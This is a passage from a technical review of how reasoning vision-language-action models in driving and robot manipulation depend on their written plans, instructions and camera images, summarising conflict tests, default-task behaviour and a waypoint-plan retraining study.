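The clearest responses to rewritten reasons all involve speed. Nguyen and colleagues tested only braking and accelerating, and Karnik and colleagues' analysis of stated intentions covers only braking. Alpamayo 1.5's poor result, 71 of 155, concerns left and right. These results might suggest that the text controls braking but not steering.

Such a difference could plausibly arise because the road usually permits a wide range of speeds but only a narrow range of directions, so the images constrain steering more tightly than speed. A model given a false reason to brake can always slow down, but one given "turn right" may have no road to turn onto.

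The evidence that steering responds less than braking is weak, however, because the braking results measure whether the motion depends on the text, while the left-right result measures whether the two agree. A model can score badly on one and well on the other, as Alpamayo 1.5 does for speed. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, its text and motion agreed only 13% of the time at 10 to 20 m from a stopped car, because the text kept calling for deceleration after the car had already slowed to a very low speed. Manalu and colleagues edited both kinds of decision, but they report only a single average distance for each edit. Splitting that distance into components along and across the lane would show whether steering responds less.

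Reasons to accelerate may also affect driving differently from reasons to brake. On the empty city street, a reason to accelerate changed individual plans slightly but made no measurable difference to how far the car had driven after 5.9 seconds. A car already near its normal speed has little need to go faster, so the result may be due more to the street than to the model.

### The claim that the reason never affects the path

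In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. Most of their benchmark tests whether models understand which things in a scene matter. At an intersection, for example, a green light affects the car now, a pedestrian by the crosswalk might affect it soon, and a parked car off to the side doesn't matter. They used 850 recorded scenes to build 7,285 questions about such relations and 1,000 reference paths for changed circumstances, such as the light turning red.

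Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to how well a model predicted the recorded path. Alpamayo 1.5 had the fourth-best path predictions but answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. When a question described changed circumstances, ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34.0%. These results don't show whether a model's own reasoning affects its path, because only the question changed and the images still showed the original scene.

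The claim about reasoning is based on a separate test of one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. Chembu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives: caution because of a pedestrian, an emergency stop, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5's five paths stayed close together, and the researchers conclude that its action stage "reads vision and ego history but never the rationale". For another model, OpenREAD, the paths spread out only after the researchers hid the images.

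One scene can't support "never", and this one is an especially weak test because an open intersection with a green light is strong visual evidence for driving on. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 ignores text when the visual evidence is strong. Chembu and colleagues also judged the spread from plotted paths, on which a shift of half a meter over 50 m would be hard to see. Manalu and colleagues found an average shift of about that size, 0.64 m, for a rewritten decision. A single plan could also look unchanged even if repeated planning led to a 20 m difference after six seconds.

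It is harder to explain why the five paths stayed together even when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the motion record, which left the text as almost the only input. Perhaps the model can't use its reasoning without images, or the substituted text never reached the action stage in their setup. Nguyen and colleagues checked for the second problem by confirming that their inserted text produced exactly the same internal state as text the model had generated itself. Running the five alternatives through that procedure on a few hundred recorded scenes, with paraphrases as a control, would show which explanation is right.

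## When the camera image decides and the words do not

Alpamayo 1.5 ignored a false statement that the road was clear when a stopped car filled its lane. Robot arms can also ignore words in much less dramatic scenes, and many go to whichever object they handled in that scene during training, regardless of the instruction. If such a robot doesn't pursue its plan's goal in a conflict test, it may have ignored both the plan and the instruction. Most of the experiments below use plain VLAs, so they only test conflicts between the image and the instruction, but reasoning VLAs learn from the same kind of demonstrations.

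### How a policy learns to do without language

A typical robot dataset covers only a few of the tasks that each scene allows, as Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, point out. If a scene comes with just one task, the image alone predicts the motion. *APT* (2026) gives a bound on how little the instruction is then worth:

$$0 \le H(a \mid O) - H(a \mid O, I) \le H(I \mid O)$$

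$H$ is entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. The middle expression is how much the lowest possible training loss drops when the policy can use the instruction $I$ as well as the image $O$. This drop can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. In LIBERO's Object suite, where each task has its own scene, that uncertainty is about zero. In the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, it is $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, at the start of a trial. If the image predicts the plan as well as the instruction, the network can ignore both.

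Fang and colleagues took three VLAs that had been trained with instructions and tested them without any. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 98.2% of Object trials and 10.0% of Goal trials, about the same as Lian and colleagues' policy, which never had instructions. The shortcut was weaker in π0.5, which succeeded in 56.6% of Object trials, and in its predecessor π0, which succeeded in 26.8%.

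They then asked the models to do new but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and the object from the scene's training task in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%. In one set of tasks, they took the training object off the table, and the three models' average rate of touching the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. Removing an object also reduces clutter, but the size of the change suggests that the arm had been going to the training object because it was in view.

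One possible remedy is to make the shortcut harder to learn. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes "task scrubbing", an extra training loss that makes the network's visual features less predictive of the task it is performing.

### Robots that start without an instruction

The image has a different effect when the scene allows many tasks. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) on the Goal suite. Each checkpoint started from the same 200 object arrangements and was given the normal instruction, an empty one, "do something" or "xxx". A robot counted as holding still if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting point, touched nothing and completed no task. With an empty instruction, none of the six held still in any episode.

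| Checkpoint | Success with the normal instruction | Completed any task with an empty instruction | Most frequent task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% | Put the wine bottle on the rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | Put the bowl on top of the cabinet |
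| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | Turn on the stove |

SmolVLA rarely finished anything, but it touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 episodes.

An ordinary success rate doesn't capture this behavior. With an empty instruction, the fine-tuned GR00T completed the task that the starting arrangement came from in only 6.5% of episodes, which makes it look nearly inactive, but it completed one of the ten tasks in 63.0% of episodes.

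When the instruction named a different task in the scene, the two GR00T checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* reports 75.8% to 98.8% for other models, which never completed the task the starting arrangement came from. In this scene, the instruction selects the task but doesn't control whether the robot moves. Both GR00T checkpoints moved every time they received an impossible request, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and completed some task in 61.0% and 73.0% of those episodes.

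Requests for absent objects had much the same effect on the fine-tuned GR00T, which completed a task in 63.5% of episodes. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) likewise found that two VLAs reacted little to the names of nonexistent objects but strongly to empty instructions and changed direction words.

*Leap-VLA* (2026) attributes the problem to the training data, which contain only successful demonstrations. The policy is never trained on an instruction it can't carry out, and it has no way to abstain. Jang and colleagues add that some researchers delete from the data the moments when the robot stands still.

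These default tasks may explain an odd result from DeepThinkVLA. Trinh and colleagues found that a robot given a swapped instruction and reasoning based on it still put the bowl on the plate in 48.3% of trials, a higher rate than for any other task. Three of the checkpoints above do this task most often when they have no instruction. If DeepThinkVLA has the same default, it was following neither the instruction nor the reasoning in many of those successful trials.

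The effect of an edit also depends on when it is made. Jang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned GR00T different instructions for the same camera image and compared the resulting action chunks. At the start of an episode, 11.1% of the pairs differed by no more than random noise would explain. By step 75, when the gripper had usually touched something, that share was 94.6%. An experimenter who changes a text that late could easily conclude that the policy never uses it.

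### Three ways to keep the robot still

Jang and colleagues first tried putting "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. The added sentence stopped none of the six checkpoints, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. SmolVLA's success rate with normal instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

The second remedy was a gate that compares two action chunks at the start of an episode, one generated from the given instruction and one from an empty string. If they differ by no more than the policy's own random variation, the gate holds the arm still. For five checkpoints, the gate stopped at least 96% of episodes with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions and wrongly stopped at most 5% with normal ones. For π0.5, it let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22.0% of the normal ones, lowering success from 96.0% to 73.5%. The blocked instructions mostly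 belonged to three tasks, including π0.5's default. This weakness is inherent to the method, because a request for the default task produces much the same motion as no request. Jang and colleagues didn't test the gate on impossible requests.

They also fine-tuned GR00T to hold still in response to empty, neutral or random text, which replaced 15% of the training instructions. Across three training runs, the robot completed no task in 1,800 episodes where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". But the arm often drifted more than 5 cm, and in one run it held still in only 1.0% of episodes with one type of input. When asked for an absent object, the robot still moved every time, and it completed some task in 66% to 70% of those episodes. The fine-tuning apparently taught it to recognize text that doesn't look like a task, but not to check whether a task is possible.

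Jang and colleagues conclude that the model should generate an explicit statement of what it is about to do and whether to start. A reasoning VLA could include this statement in its plan, but a plan that reads "wait" would help only if the action stage followed it.

### Instructions that the network encodes but the arm ignores

A robot that goes to the wrong object may have lost the information in its instruction, or it may have kept that information without acting on it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept each Object scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible, reachable object. Four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 and GR00T went for the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

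The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers that recover a fact from a network's internal state, on π0.5 and GR00T. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, but they were applied to the part of the network that processes the instruction, which had just received the object's name. The result therefore shows only that the name had not been lost. The network may still have failed to connect it to anything on the table.

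In a second test, the researchers decoded a provisional action from each layer of the action stage and measured how much it changed when the instruction did. Naming another object in the scene changed these provisional actions more than naming an absent one did, so the new instruction did affect the computation, but it rarely changed which object the robot chose. Jiang and colleagues also found that training on the robot tasks made the internal representation of instructions depend more on the scene and less on the target, but they don't claim to have found the cause of the failure.

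Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, got closer to a cause by blocking connections inside π0.5. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. The instruction can influence π0.5's motion by changing how the network processes the image, which helps locate the named object, or by acting directly on the motor commands.

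| Connection blocked | Reached the moved object, out of 200 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Instruction to image | 0 |
| Instruction to motor commands | 64 |

The route through the image therefore guides the arm to the object's new position, while the direct route pulls it back to the old one. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route hardly affected performance, and the robot reached its target in 199 of 200 trials. Ordinary tests can't reveal the problem because both routes lead to the same spot.

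Zhang and colleagues used this to correct the policy without retraining it. At each step in which π0.5 refines its action chunk, they replaced the predicted direction of change $v$ with

$$\tilde v = v + k\,(v - v_{\text{no image route}}) - (v - v_{\text{no direct route}})$$

which strengthens the effect of the image route by a factor set by $k$ and subtracts that of the direct route. On a benchmark with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

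In the same study, Zhang and colleagues separated two similar-looking shortcuts by requesting a different object in an unchanged scene. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the location of the scene's usual task, while π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in training. The instruction did control the last three models, but by selecting a location learned in training. This second shortcut could also explain some of Jiang and colleagues' results. If the original object stands where the requested one was in training, an arm that goes to that location will pick up the original.

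### Color words that trigger a direction

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test that clearly shows such a shortcut. A scene held a red and a blue object, one at the top and one at the bottom. The models had seen all the objects and positions in training, where the word "red" was paired with a downward movement. The test recombined layouts and instructions so that "red" referred to the object at the top. The table shows how often each robot went for the correct object.

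| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

A robot that ignored the words but always chose one of the two objects would have scores that add up to 100% for each pair of words. GR00T's color scores add up to 10%, so it must have used the words, but it used them to select a direction of movement. Being-H0.5 leaned towards the top object whatever the instruction. π0.5's pairs add up to 115% and 105%, close to the 100% expected from ignoring the words.

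π0.5 also often stopped early. The researchers suggest that "red" called for a downward movement while the image called for an upward one, and that the two nearly cancelled out. They didn't test this, but it is a plausible way for a robot in a conflict test to reach neither goal, as InstructVLA and MolmoAct did in most of their trials.

### Pairing true and false premises

A robot that fails a task can also appear to have sensibly refused it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore runs each task twice from the same starting state, once with a valid instruction and once with a faulty one. The faulty instruction contradicts itself, names an absent object, assumes a false spatial relation or asks for something physically impossible. The benchmark scores both runs on the valid instruction's goal.

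All eight VLAs completed that goal less often with the false premise. OpenVLA's rate fell from 78.7% to 22.5%, but π0.5's fell only from 94.5% to 77.2%. When the instruction contradicted itself, π0.5's rate barely changed, from 95.0% to 93.8%. The tasks come from all four LIBERO suites, and in three of them the scene largely reveals the task, so the visual shortcut could explain much of this persistence.

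Hou and colleagues examined the failures in pairs where the robot succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the false one. Depending on the model, the gripper still made an average of 59% to 74% of its normal approach to the original object. The first 20 actions were also similar under the two instructions, with average similarity scores from 0.65 to 0.85. The researchers call this pattern "Failed Persistence".

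The path similarity is weak evidence on its own. A similarity score of 0.65 corresponds to paths roughly 4 cm apart, and any two reaches from the same starting position will be close together at first. Comparing the failed run with a valid run towards a different object would show how much of the similarity is specific to the original goal.

Prompting the models to check the premises before acting didn't make them refuse consistently. It lowered OpenVLA's completion rate by 5.4 points on false-premise tasks but by 20.2 points on valid ones. π0-FAST's rate fell by 20.8 points on false-premise tasks and 38.8 points on valid ones.

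### How to score a conflict test

Because of such habits, a conflict test with two reachable goals must record whether the robot reaches the instruction's goal, the plan's goal or neither. A test that scored only the instruction's goal would count following the plan and following a visual habit as the same failure. When the instruction names the scene's usual task, the test would even count acting from habit as following the instruction.

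A scene that allows both goals may still bias the robot toward one. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 episodes without any instruction, so a test that always assigned this goal to the instruction would exaggerate the instruction's influence. Experimenters can measure the bias by running the policy with both texts empty, and balance it by swapping the instruction's goal with the plan's in half of the trials. They should also confirm that the robot can reach each goal when the two texts agree.

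"Neither" can be split further by checking, as Jang and colleagues do, whether the robot completed any of the scene's tasks, touched something, moved without contact or held still. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes robots that were given new combinations of familiar objects and destinations. When they completed a familiar task instead, that task almost always shared its object or destination with the request. For example, a robot told to put the wine bottle on the plate might put the bowl there, following half of the instruction.

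Experimenters also need to check that the changed text reaches the policy. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that the released code for LIBERO-PRO, a popular benchmark with altered tasks, gave policies the original instruction while scoring the changed task, so a robot that followed its instructions perfectly would fail. After correcting the error, the researchers ran a simple scripted robot that took its target from the instruction, and it succeeded in 90 of 100 trials. π0.5 succeeded in only 11.0%, so the error does not explain its failure.

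By these standards, the two studies of DeepThinkVLA are the least conclusive, because neither measured how often the robot achieved the goal named in the edited reasoning. Huang and colleagues measured success on both the goal in the instruction and the goal in the reasoning. GraspVLA's result is hard to explain by a visual habit, especially as the policy learned to grasp from a separate synthetic dataset. The InstructVLA and MolmoAct results would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the robot picked up the unrelated object in the scene.

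## A waypoint plan that the action stage ignored until it was retrained

GraspVLA, InstructVLA and MolmoAct differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which design choice makes a robot follow its plan. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the comparison within one system. They kept the data, starting weights and number of training steps the same, and changed how the plan enters the action stage. In the first version, the robot did equally well when they erased the target positions from its plan. After they gave those positions a more direct route into the action stage and changed the training, erasing them lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points.

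### A plan made of positions

The system is an adaptation of π0.5 in which the vision-language model serves as the planner. From the camera images, the instruction and the arm's current position, it generates up to seven waypoints. Each has three parts:

- a target $q$, which in simulation is six numbers for the gripper's position and angle
- a gripper state $g$, open or closed
- a duration $d$, the number of motor commands (at most 32) that should bring the arm to the target

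A smaller network, the action expert, carries out one waypoint at a time. It receives the waypoint and the arm's measured position $s$, and it also has access to the planner's encoding of the images $O$ and the instruction $I$. Starting from random noise $\epsilon$, it generates the commands

$$a_{1:d} = \pi(O, I, s, q, g, d; \epsilon)$$

On the fruit table, the waypoints for "pick up the apple" might follow an arc that ends at the apple, where the gripper closes. If the planner placed them on the way to the orange instead, the action expert would still have the apple in its instruction and both fruits in its images. Xie and colleagues built this arrangement for their experiment. (In the original model, by the account in *π0.5* (2025), the action stage works from a written subtask in place of the user's instruction.)

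The waypoints for training come from human demonstrations. An existing algorithm picks a few moments from each recording so that straight lines between them stay close to the recorded path. Xie and colleagues made it also keep every moment when the gripper opened or closed. On LIBERO-Long, waypoints are typically 7 commands apart, or about a third of a second, which makes the plan much more detailed than one like "reach for the apple".

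The original planner generated each waypoint one number at a time, which took up to 57 runs of the large model per plan. On a real two-armed robot, generating a plan took 1.09 seconds, about twice as long as the movement that followed, and the arms stood still 71% of the time. A faster planner generates a whole waypoint per run, so it needs at most 8 runs and 0.125 seconds per plan. This also gives the scene less time to change before the arms act. With the faster planner, the average success rate on LIBERO fell from 96.70% to 95.85%. The baseline below uses this planner.

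### Sensitivity and utility

The action expert starts from random noise, so its commands vary somewhat even when all its inputs stay the same. Xie and colleagues use this variation as a yardstick. Their first measure, sensitivity, compares the effect of altering a waypoint with the effect of drawing new noise:

$$S(\delta) = \frac{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi(q+\delta;\, \epsilon) - \pi(q;\, \epsilon) \rVert}{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi(q;\, \epsilon') - \pi(q;\, \epsilon) \rVert}$$

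In the numerator, the target moves by $\delta$ while the images, instruction and noise stay fixed. In the denominator, only the noise changes, from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon'$. A sensitivity of 100% means moving the target by $\delta$ changes the commands as much as changing the noise does. The medians are over 64 stretches of movement.

Utility measures what the target contributes to success:

$$U = \text{SR}(P) - \text{SR}(\tilde P), \qquad \tilde q_i = s_i$$

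SR is the success rate on the instruction's task, $P$ is the planner's own plan, and $\tilde P$ is the same plan with every target set to the arm's position at the start of that stretch. The gripper states and durations are unchanged.

A robot that followed an erased plan exactly would stay where it was and never reach anything, so utility would equal its entire normal success rate. For a robot that normally succeeds in 90% of trials, utility could therefore range from about 0 to 90 points.

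### A target that made no difference

The baseline passes the target to the action expert as a few extra tokens. Erasing the target changed the commands 0.6% as much as new noise did. In 500 trials on LIBERO-Long, the success rate was 91.0% with or without the targets. A person who tried to correct this robot by moving a waypoint would probably have seen no effect.

The action expert did respond to its other inputs. An image from a different scene changed the commands by 281% of the noise effect, a different instruction by 158%, and four additional steps of duration by 19%. Changing the instruction had more than 250 times the effect of erasing the target. The two edits aren't equivalent, since only the new instruction names another task. But erasing the target is not a minor edit, because an arm that followed the erased plan would stop.

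Xie and colleagues report the erasure test only for LIBERO-Long, where a robot can easily do without a plan because the scene usually reveals the task. The Goal suite would be somewhat more demanding, but the action expert would still have the instruction.

Ordinary training allows this because the plan comes from the same demonstration as the images and the instruction, as in other reasoning VLAs. The network can therefore learn the right commands without using the plan. The starting weights probably made the network more likely to do so, since π0.5 could already turn images and instructions into motion.

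Other researchers had noticed that goals can get lost between planning and motion. *Hierarchical Action Models for Open-World Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes HAMSTER, an earlier system whose developers traced some failures to the arm leaving the path its planner had drawn. *DeRail* (2026) reports tests in which the user's instruction changed while π0.5 was moving. Differences between the tasks persisted throughout the vision-language model but became much weaker in the action expert. This suggests a problem in the same part of the network, although the tests changed the instruction rather than a plan.

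### A direct route for the target, and why it failed

Xie and colleagues gave the target a second route into the action expert. They first express it as a displacement from the arm's current position, with each dimension divided by the typical spread of such displacements in the demonstrations:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{q - s}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

A small network turns $\hat\Delta$ and the gripper state into a vector $r$, which then enters every layer of the action expert. To do this, they reuse a signal that π0.5 already has. The action expert refines noise into commands over several steps, usually ten, and at each step it needs to know how far the process has come. In the convention that Pham, Nguyen Le and colleagues (2026), in *MambaAct*, spell out, a time value $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise down to 0 for finished commands. The network encodes $t$ as a vector $\phi(t)$, and each layer uses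 this vector to adjust its own processing. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the operation as

$$z = (1 + \alpha) \odot \text{RMS}(h) + \beta, \qquad h' = h + \gamma \odot F(z)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, RMS rescales it to a standard size, and $F$ is the layer's main computation. The scale $\alpha$, the shift $\beta$ and the gate $\gamma$ all come from $\phi(t)$. The action expert performs this operation twice in each of its 18 layers, so adding $r$ to $\phi(t)$ lets the target influence the computation in 36 places. The small network's output weights start at zero, so when training begins, $r$ is zero and the action expert behaves as it did before.

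With nothing else changed in the training, this direct route ruined the robot. It succeeded in only 15% of LIBERO-Long trials, and all its failures were timeouts. The cause that Xie and colleagues propose is a shortcut. In a demonstration, the displacement to the next waypoint is roughly the sum of the commands that lead there:

$$q - s \approx \sum_{k=1}^{d} a_k$$

If the target is 7 cm to the right and the duration is 7, "1 cm to the right" is close to the correct answer for every command. This guess is even better because the algorithm places waypoints where straight lines fit the recorded path. The network can therefore do well in training by dividing the displacement by the duration, so training does little to teach it to use the camera. Xie and colleagues call this the displacement-integrator shortcut.

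The shortcut depends on the target being so near in time. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) shows that goals further ahead carry less information about the current action, because different paths can merge before they reach the goal. A sentence such as "reach for the orange" would carry far less information about the next few commands than a position a third of a second ahead.

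When the robot runs, the targets come from the planner and contain errors that recorded targets don't have. An arm that makes little use of its camera can't correct them. *GAE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of following a planner's waypoints in a different system. One converted them directly into joint movements without using the scene's three-dimensional shape, and the other used a learned action stage that took the shape into account. After brief fine-tuning of the planner, success was 32% with direct conversion and 56% with the learned stage. After four times as much fine-tuning, success was 52% and 58%, so direct conversion was much less of a disadvantage with a better planner.

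The slower planner used in Xie and colleagues' failed version can't explain the 15%, because the same planner succeeded in 92.2% of LIBERO-Long trials with the original target input.

### Why high sensitivity is not enough

The failed version had a sensitivity of 348%, by far the highest in the study. Its utility was also high, since it lost 14 of its 15 points when the targets were erased. One would expect this from an arm that simply follows the displacement, because erasing a target sets the displacement to zero. The policy was faithful to its plan in the sense used here. But its response to a different camera image had fallen to 27% of the baseline's, and it could no longer do the tasks.

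Another weakness of sensitivity is that it doesn't measure direction. The commands could change a great deal without bringing the arm closer to the target. ORION's path, for example, shifted when Nguyen and colleagues filled its reasoning with one repeated word. Xie and colleagues therefore consider sensitivity together with utility, the success rate with the intact plan, and the response to images.

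### Making the target useful but unreliable

The successful version keeps the direct route and adds three constraints. One is a limit on when the target can act through this route. The signal that each layer receives becomes

$$\phi(t) + G(t)\, r, \qquad G(t) = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{t - 0.2}{0.3},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. With ten steps, $r$ has its full strength in the first six, two thirds and then one third of it in the next two, and none in the last two. The idea is that the target should set the rough direction of the movement, while the images guide the final refinement.

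Xie and colleagues also add random noise to the target during training, but not to the commands the network has to imitate. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 in the units of $\hat\Delta$. If displacements along one axis typically vary by 3 cm, the target is off by about 2 cm. Spreading the displacement over the duration now gives the wrong commands, so the network has to use the images to work out where the arm should go.

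Finally, in 15% of cases, training replaces the target with a learned vector that stands for "no goal", so the action expert also has to act without one. The noise and the replacements apply to the original target tokens as well as to the direct route, because otherwise the tokens would still contain an exact copy of the target and the shortcut would remain available. When the robot runs, it receives the clean target, and only the time limit still applies.

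Because Xie and colleagues didn't test the three constraints separately, their results don't show which of them matter. Other systems provide some evidence. Liu and colleagues found that moderate noise on the target poses during training raised success on long tasks from 43% to 60%, while too much noise lowered it to 41%. In *SLA* (2026), the network could use the robot's own joint state as a shortcut. Withholding that state in a quarter of training examples raised average success from 38.1% to 79.2%, but withholding it in every example gave only 56.7%. Both results suggest that an input helps most when the network can use it but can't rely on it completely.

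### What changed after the repair

The table compares the three versions on LIBERO-Long. All success rates are for the instruction's task.

| | Baseline | Direct route without constraints | Direct route with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to erasing the target | 0.6% | 348% | 42.6% |
| Sensitivity to a longer duration | 19% | 106% | 26.4% |
| Response to a different image, relative to the baseline | 100% | 27% | 82% |
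| Success with the intact plan | 91.0% | 15% | 96.2% |
| Success with the targets erased | 91.0% | about 1% | 88.8% |
| Utility, in points | 0.0 | 14 | 7.4 |

The repaired policy uses its targets and still responds to its camera. Its success rate with the intact plan also rose by 5.2 points. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of this gain could be due to chance. When Pham and colleagues trained π0.5 three times, its success rate on the same suite had a standard deviation of 0.43 points. The standard deviation for their own variant was 1.52 points, and the 5.2-point gain is large compared with either. The gains on the other suites were 0.6 points on Spatial, 1.8 on Object and 2.8 on Goal, and the smallest of these could easily be chance.

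The plan's influence is still modest after retraining. With every target erased, the robot completed the task in 88.8% of trials, even though the plan, followed literally, would have kept it in place. The remaining gripper states and durations may have helped, but the direction of movement must have come mostly from the images and the instruction. Changing the camera image altered the commands about six times as much as erasing the target did.

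The higher success rate may not come from following the plan. The noise and the replaced targets might have made the action expert better in general. If that were the whole explanation, the repaired robot should have beaten the baseline's 91.0% even with its targets erased, but it did slightly worse. However, an erased target misleads the robot as well as withholding information, so it could have hidden a general improvement. Running the robot with the "no goal" vector would separate the two effects, because the network learned in training what that vector means.

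On the real two-armed robot, the three tasks were putting a pepper and a banana into separate boxes, swapping two peppers between plates, and placing objects on a shelf by color. The repaired version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, the original version with the slow planner in 48, and the baseline in 46. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Xie and colleagues didn't repeat the erasure test on this robot, so the evidence that the repair makes the arm use its targets comes only from simulation.

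### Waypoints that lead to the wrong object

Xie and colleagues never gave the robot a waypoint plan that contradicted its instruction. Erasing the target removes one goal without supplying another. Huang and colleagues' shuffling would supply a second goal by pairing the planner's waypoints for "pick up the orange" with the instruction "pick up the apple". The Goal suite would suit this test better than LIBERO-Long.

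The baseline would almost certainly not go for the orange, because its commands depend so little on the target. The repaired version is much harder to predict, because Xie and colleagues measured the effect of a different instruction only in the baseline. The repair may have reduced the instruction's influence while increasing the target's.

Training with noise might even lead the action expert to correct waypoints that head for the wrong object. Waypoints are so close together in time that the first ones on the way to the orange may lie only a short distance from those on the way to the apple. The action expert has learned to treat small errors in the target as noise and correct them using its other inputs, including the instruction. But the training noise points in a different direction each time, while waypoints for the orange would all shift the motion the same way. Small shifts can add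 up, as they did when Alpamayo 1.5 received a false reason to brake at every step.

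## Designs in which the action stage reads only the plan or only the instruction

Xie and colleagues' repaired policy could follow waypoints to the orange or steer back towards the apple, because its action expert receives both the plan and the instruction. Some designers avoid this ambiguity by giving the action stage only the plan, or by using reasoning in training and leaving it out when the robot runs. The action stage then can't receive a plan and an instruction that disagree, but the robot also loses whatever the missing text would have contributed.

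### Replacing the instruction with a subtask

If the action stage receives only the plan and the camera images, the sum over plans from the two-step form becomes

$$P(a \mid O, I) = \sum_R P(a \mid R, O)\, P(R \mid O, I)$$

The instruction $I$ still affects the plan $R$, but it no longer appears in the factor that produces the action. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) use this as the general form of hierarchical robot systems, and they count *π0.5* and *Hi Robot* (2025) among them. In their full version, the planner also uses earlier images, and each command lasts for several seconds or until a check ends it.

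When a robot's action stage reads only the plan, part of the result of a conflict test is known in advance. If the plan is "reach for the orange", the instruction "pick up the apple" can't change the motion. The arm might still grasp the apple because of visual associations learned in training, but not because of the instruction. GraspVLA behaved much like this even though its action expert could attend to the instruction.

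Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, built a plan-only system for long household jobs, such as tidying a room in 25 steps. Its planner receives the user's instruction, a written memory of what the robot has done, the previous subtask and the current images, and it writes the next subtask. The low-level policy has a single slot $c$ for language, besides the images $O$ and the robot's measured state $s$:

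$$a = \pi(O, s, c), \qquad c = I \ \text{(direct)} \quad \text{or} \quad c = R \ \text{(hierarchical)}$$

This let them run the same low-level policy on a real robot in both ways, with ten trials per task.

| Task | Successes with the full instruction | Successes with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 4 | 5 |
| Prepare ingredients | 2 | 4 |
| Stir-fry tomato and egg | 0 | 4 |
| Make milk tea | 5 | 5 |
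| All four | 27.5% | 45.0% |

With only 40 trials each way, the overall difference is less than two standard errors. The largest gain was on the stir-fry, and some of it may come from the planner's memory rather than the shorter commands. Salt hardly changes how the food looks, so the policies that worked from the full instruction tended to add it repeatedly or leave it out. The planner keeps a record of whether the robot has added it.

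Cai and colleagues warn that with this design "the robot may execute the wrong subtask perfectly". In a test with three different tasks at a makeup table, where the scene didn't reveal which one the user wanted, their low-level policy completed the requested task in 29 of 30 trials. It would presumably carry out a wrong command just as reliably.

Much of the design therefore concerns how to choose the subtask. When the planner's word probabilities suggest uncertainty, it proposes several subtasks, and a second network predicts what the scene would look like after each. A third network scores how well each predicted image matches the user's instruction. The search can look several subtasks ahead before a final model writes the command.

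One task was to sort four books by height, swapping two at a time. From starting arrangements not in the training data, the planner chose the right next swap 74.0% of the time with the search and 50.0% without it. Across three tasks on real robots, successes rose from 16 to 23 out of 30. The search uses the instruction a second time, but only before the command is sent. The planner can correct a wrong swap after it receives a new image, but it can't correct an irreversible mistake such as cracking an egg over the wrong bowl.

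### Correct subtasks that the arm misunderstands

A robot that acts only on its plan can also fail when the plan is right. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.0 as a planner that controlled a VLA on a real arm through subtask sentences alone. One task was to put a screw on a plate, but screws are not named in the VLA's robot training data. The planner correctly wrote "grasp the screw", and the arm picked up something else. The planner could tell the arm to drop the wrong object, but its next command was "grasp the screw" again, with the same result.

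The researchers scored each task by the share of steps completed. On the screw task, this subtask-only system scored 30%, while an ordinary OpenVLA given the full instruction scored 60%. Across all ten tasks, the subtask-only system did better, scoring 64% to OpenVLA's 48%. The single-task scores appear to rest on about five trials each, so the screw result is better taken as an illustration than as a measurement.

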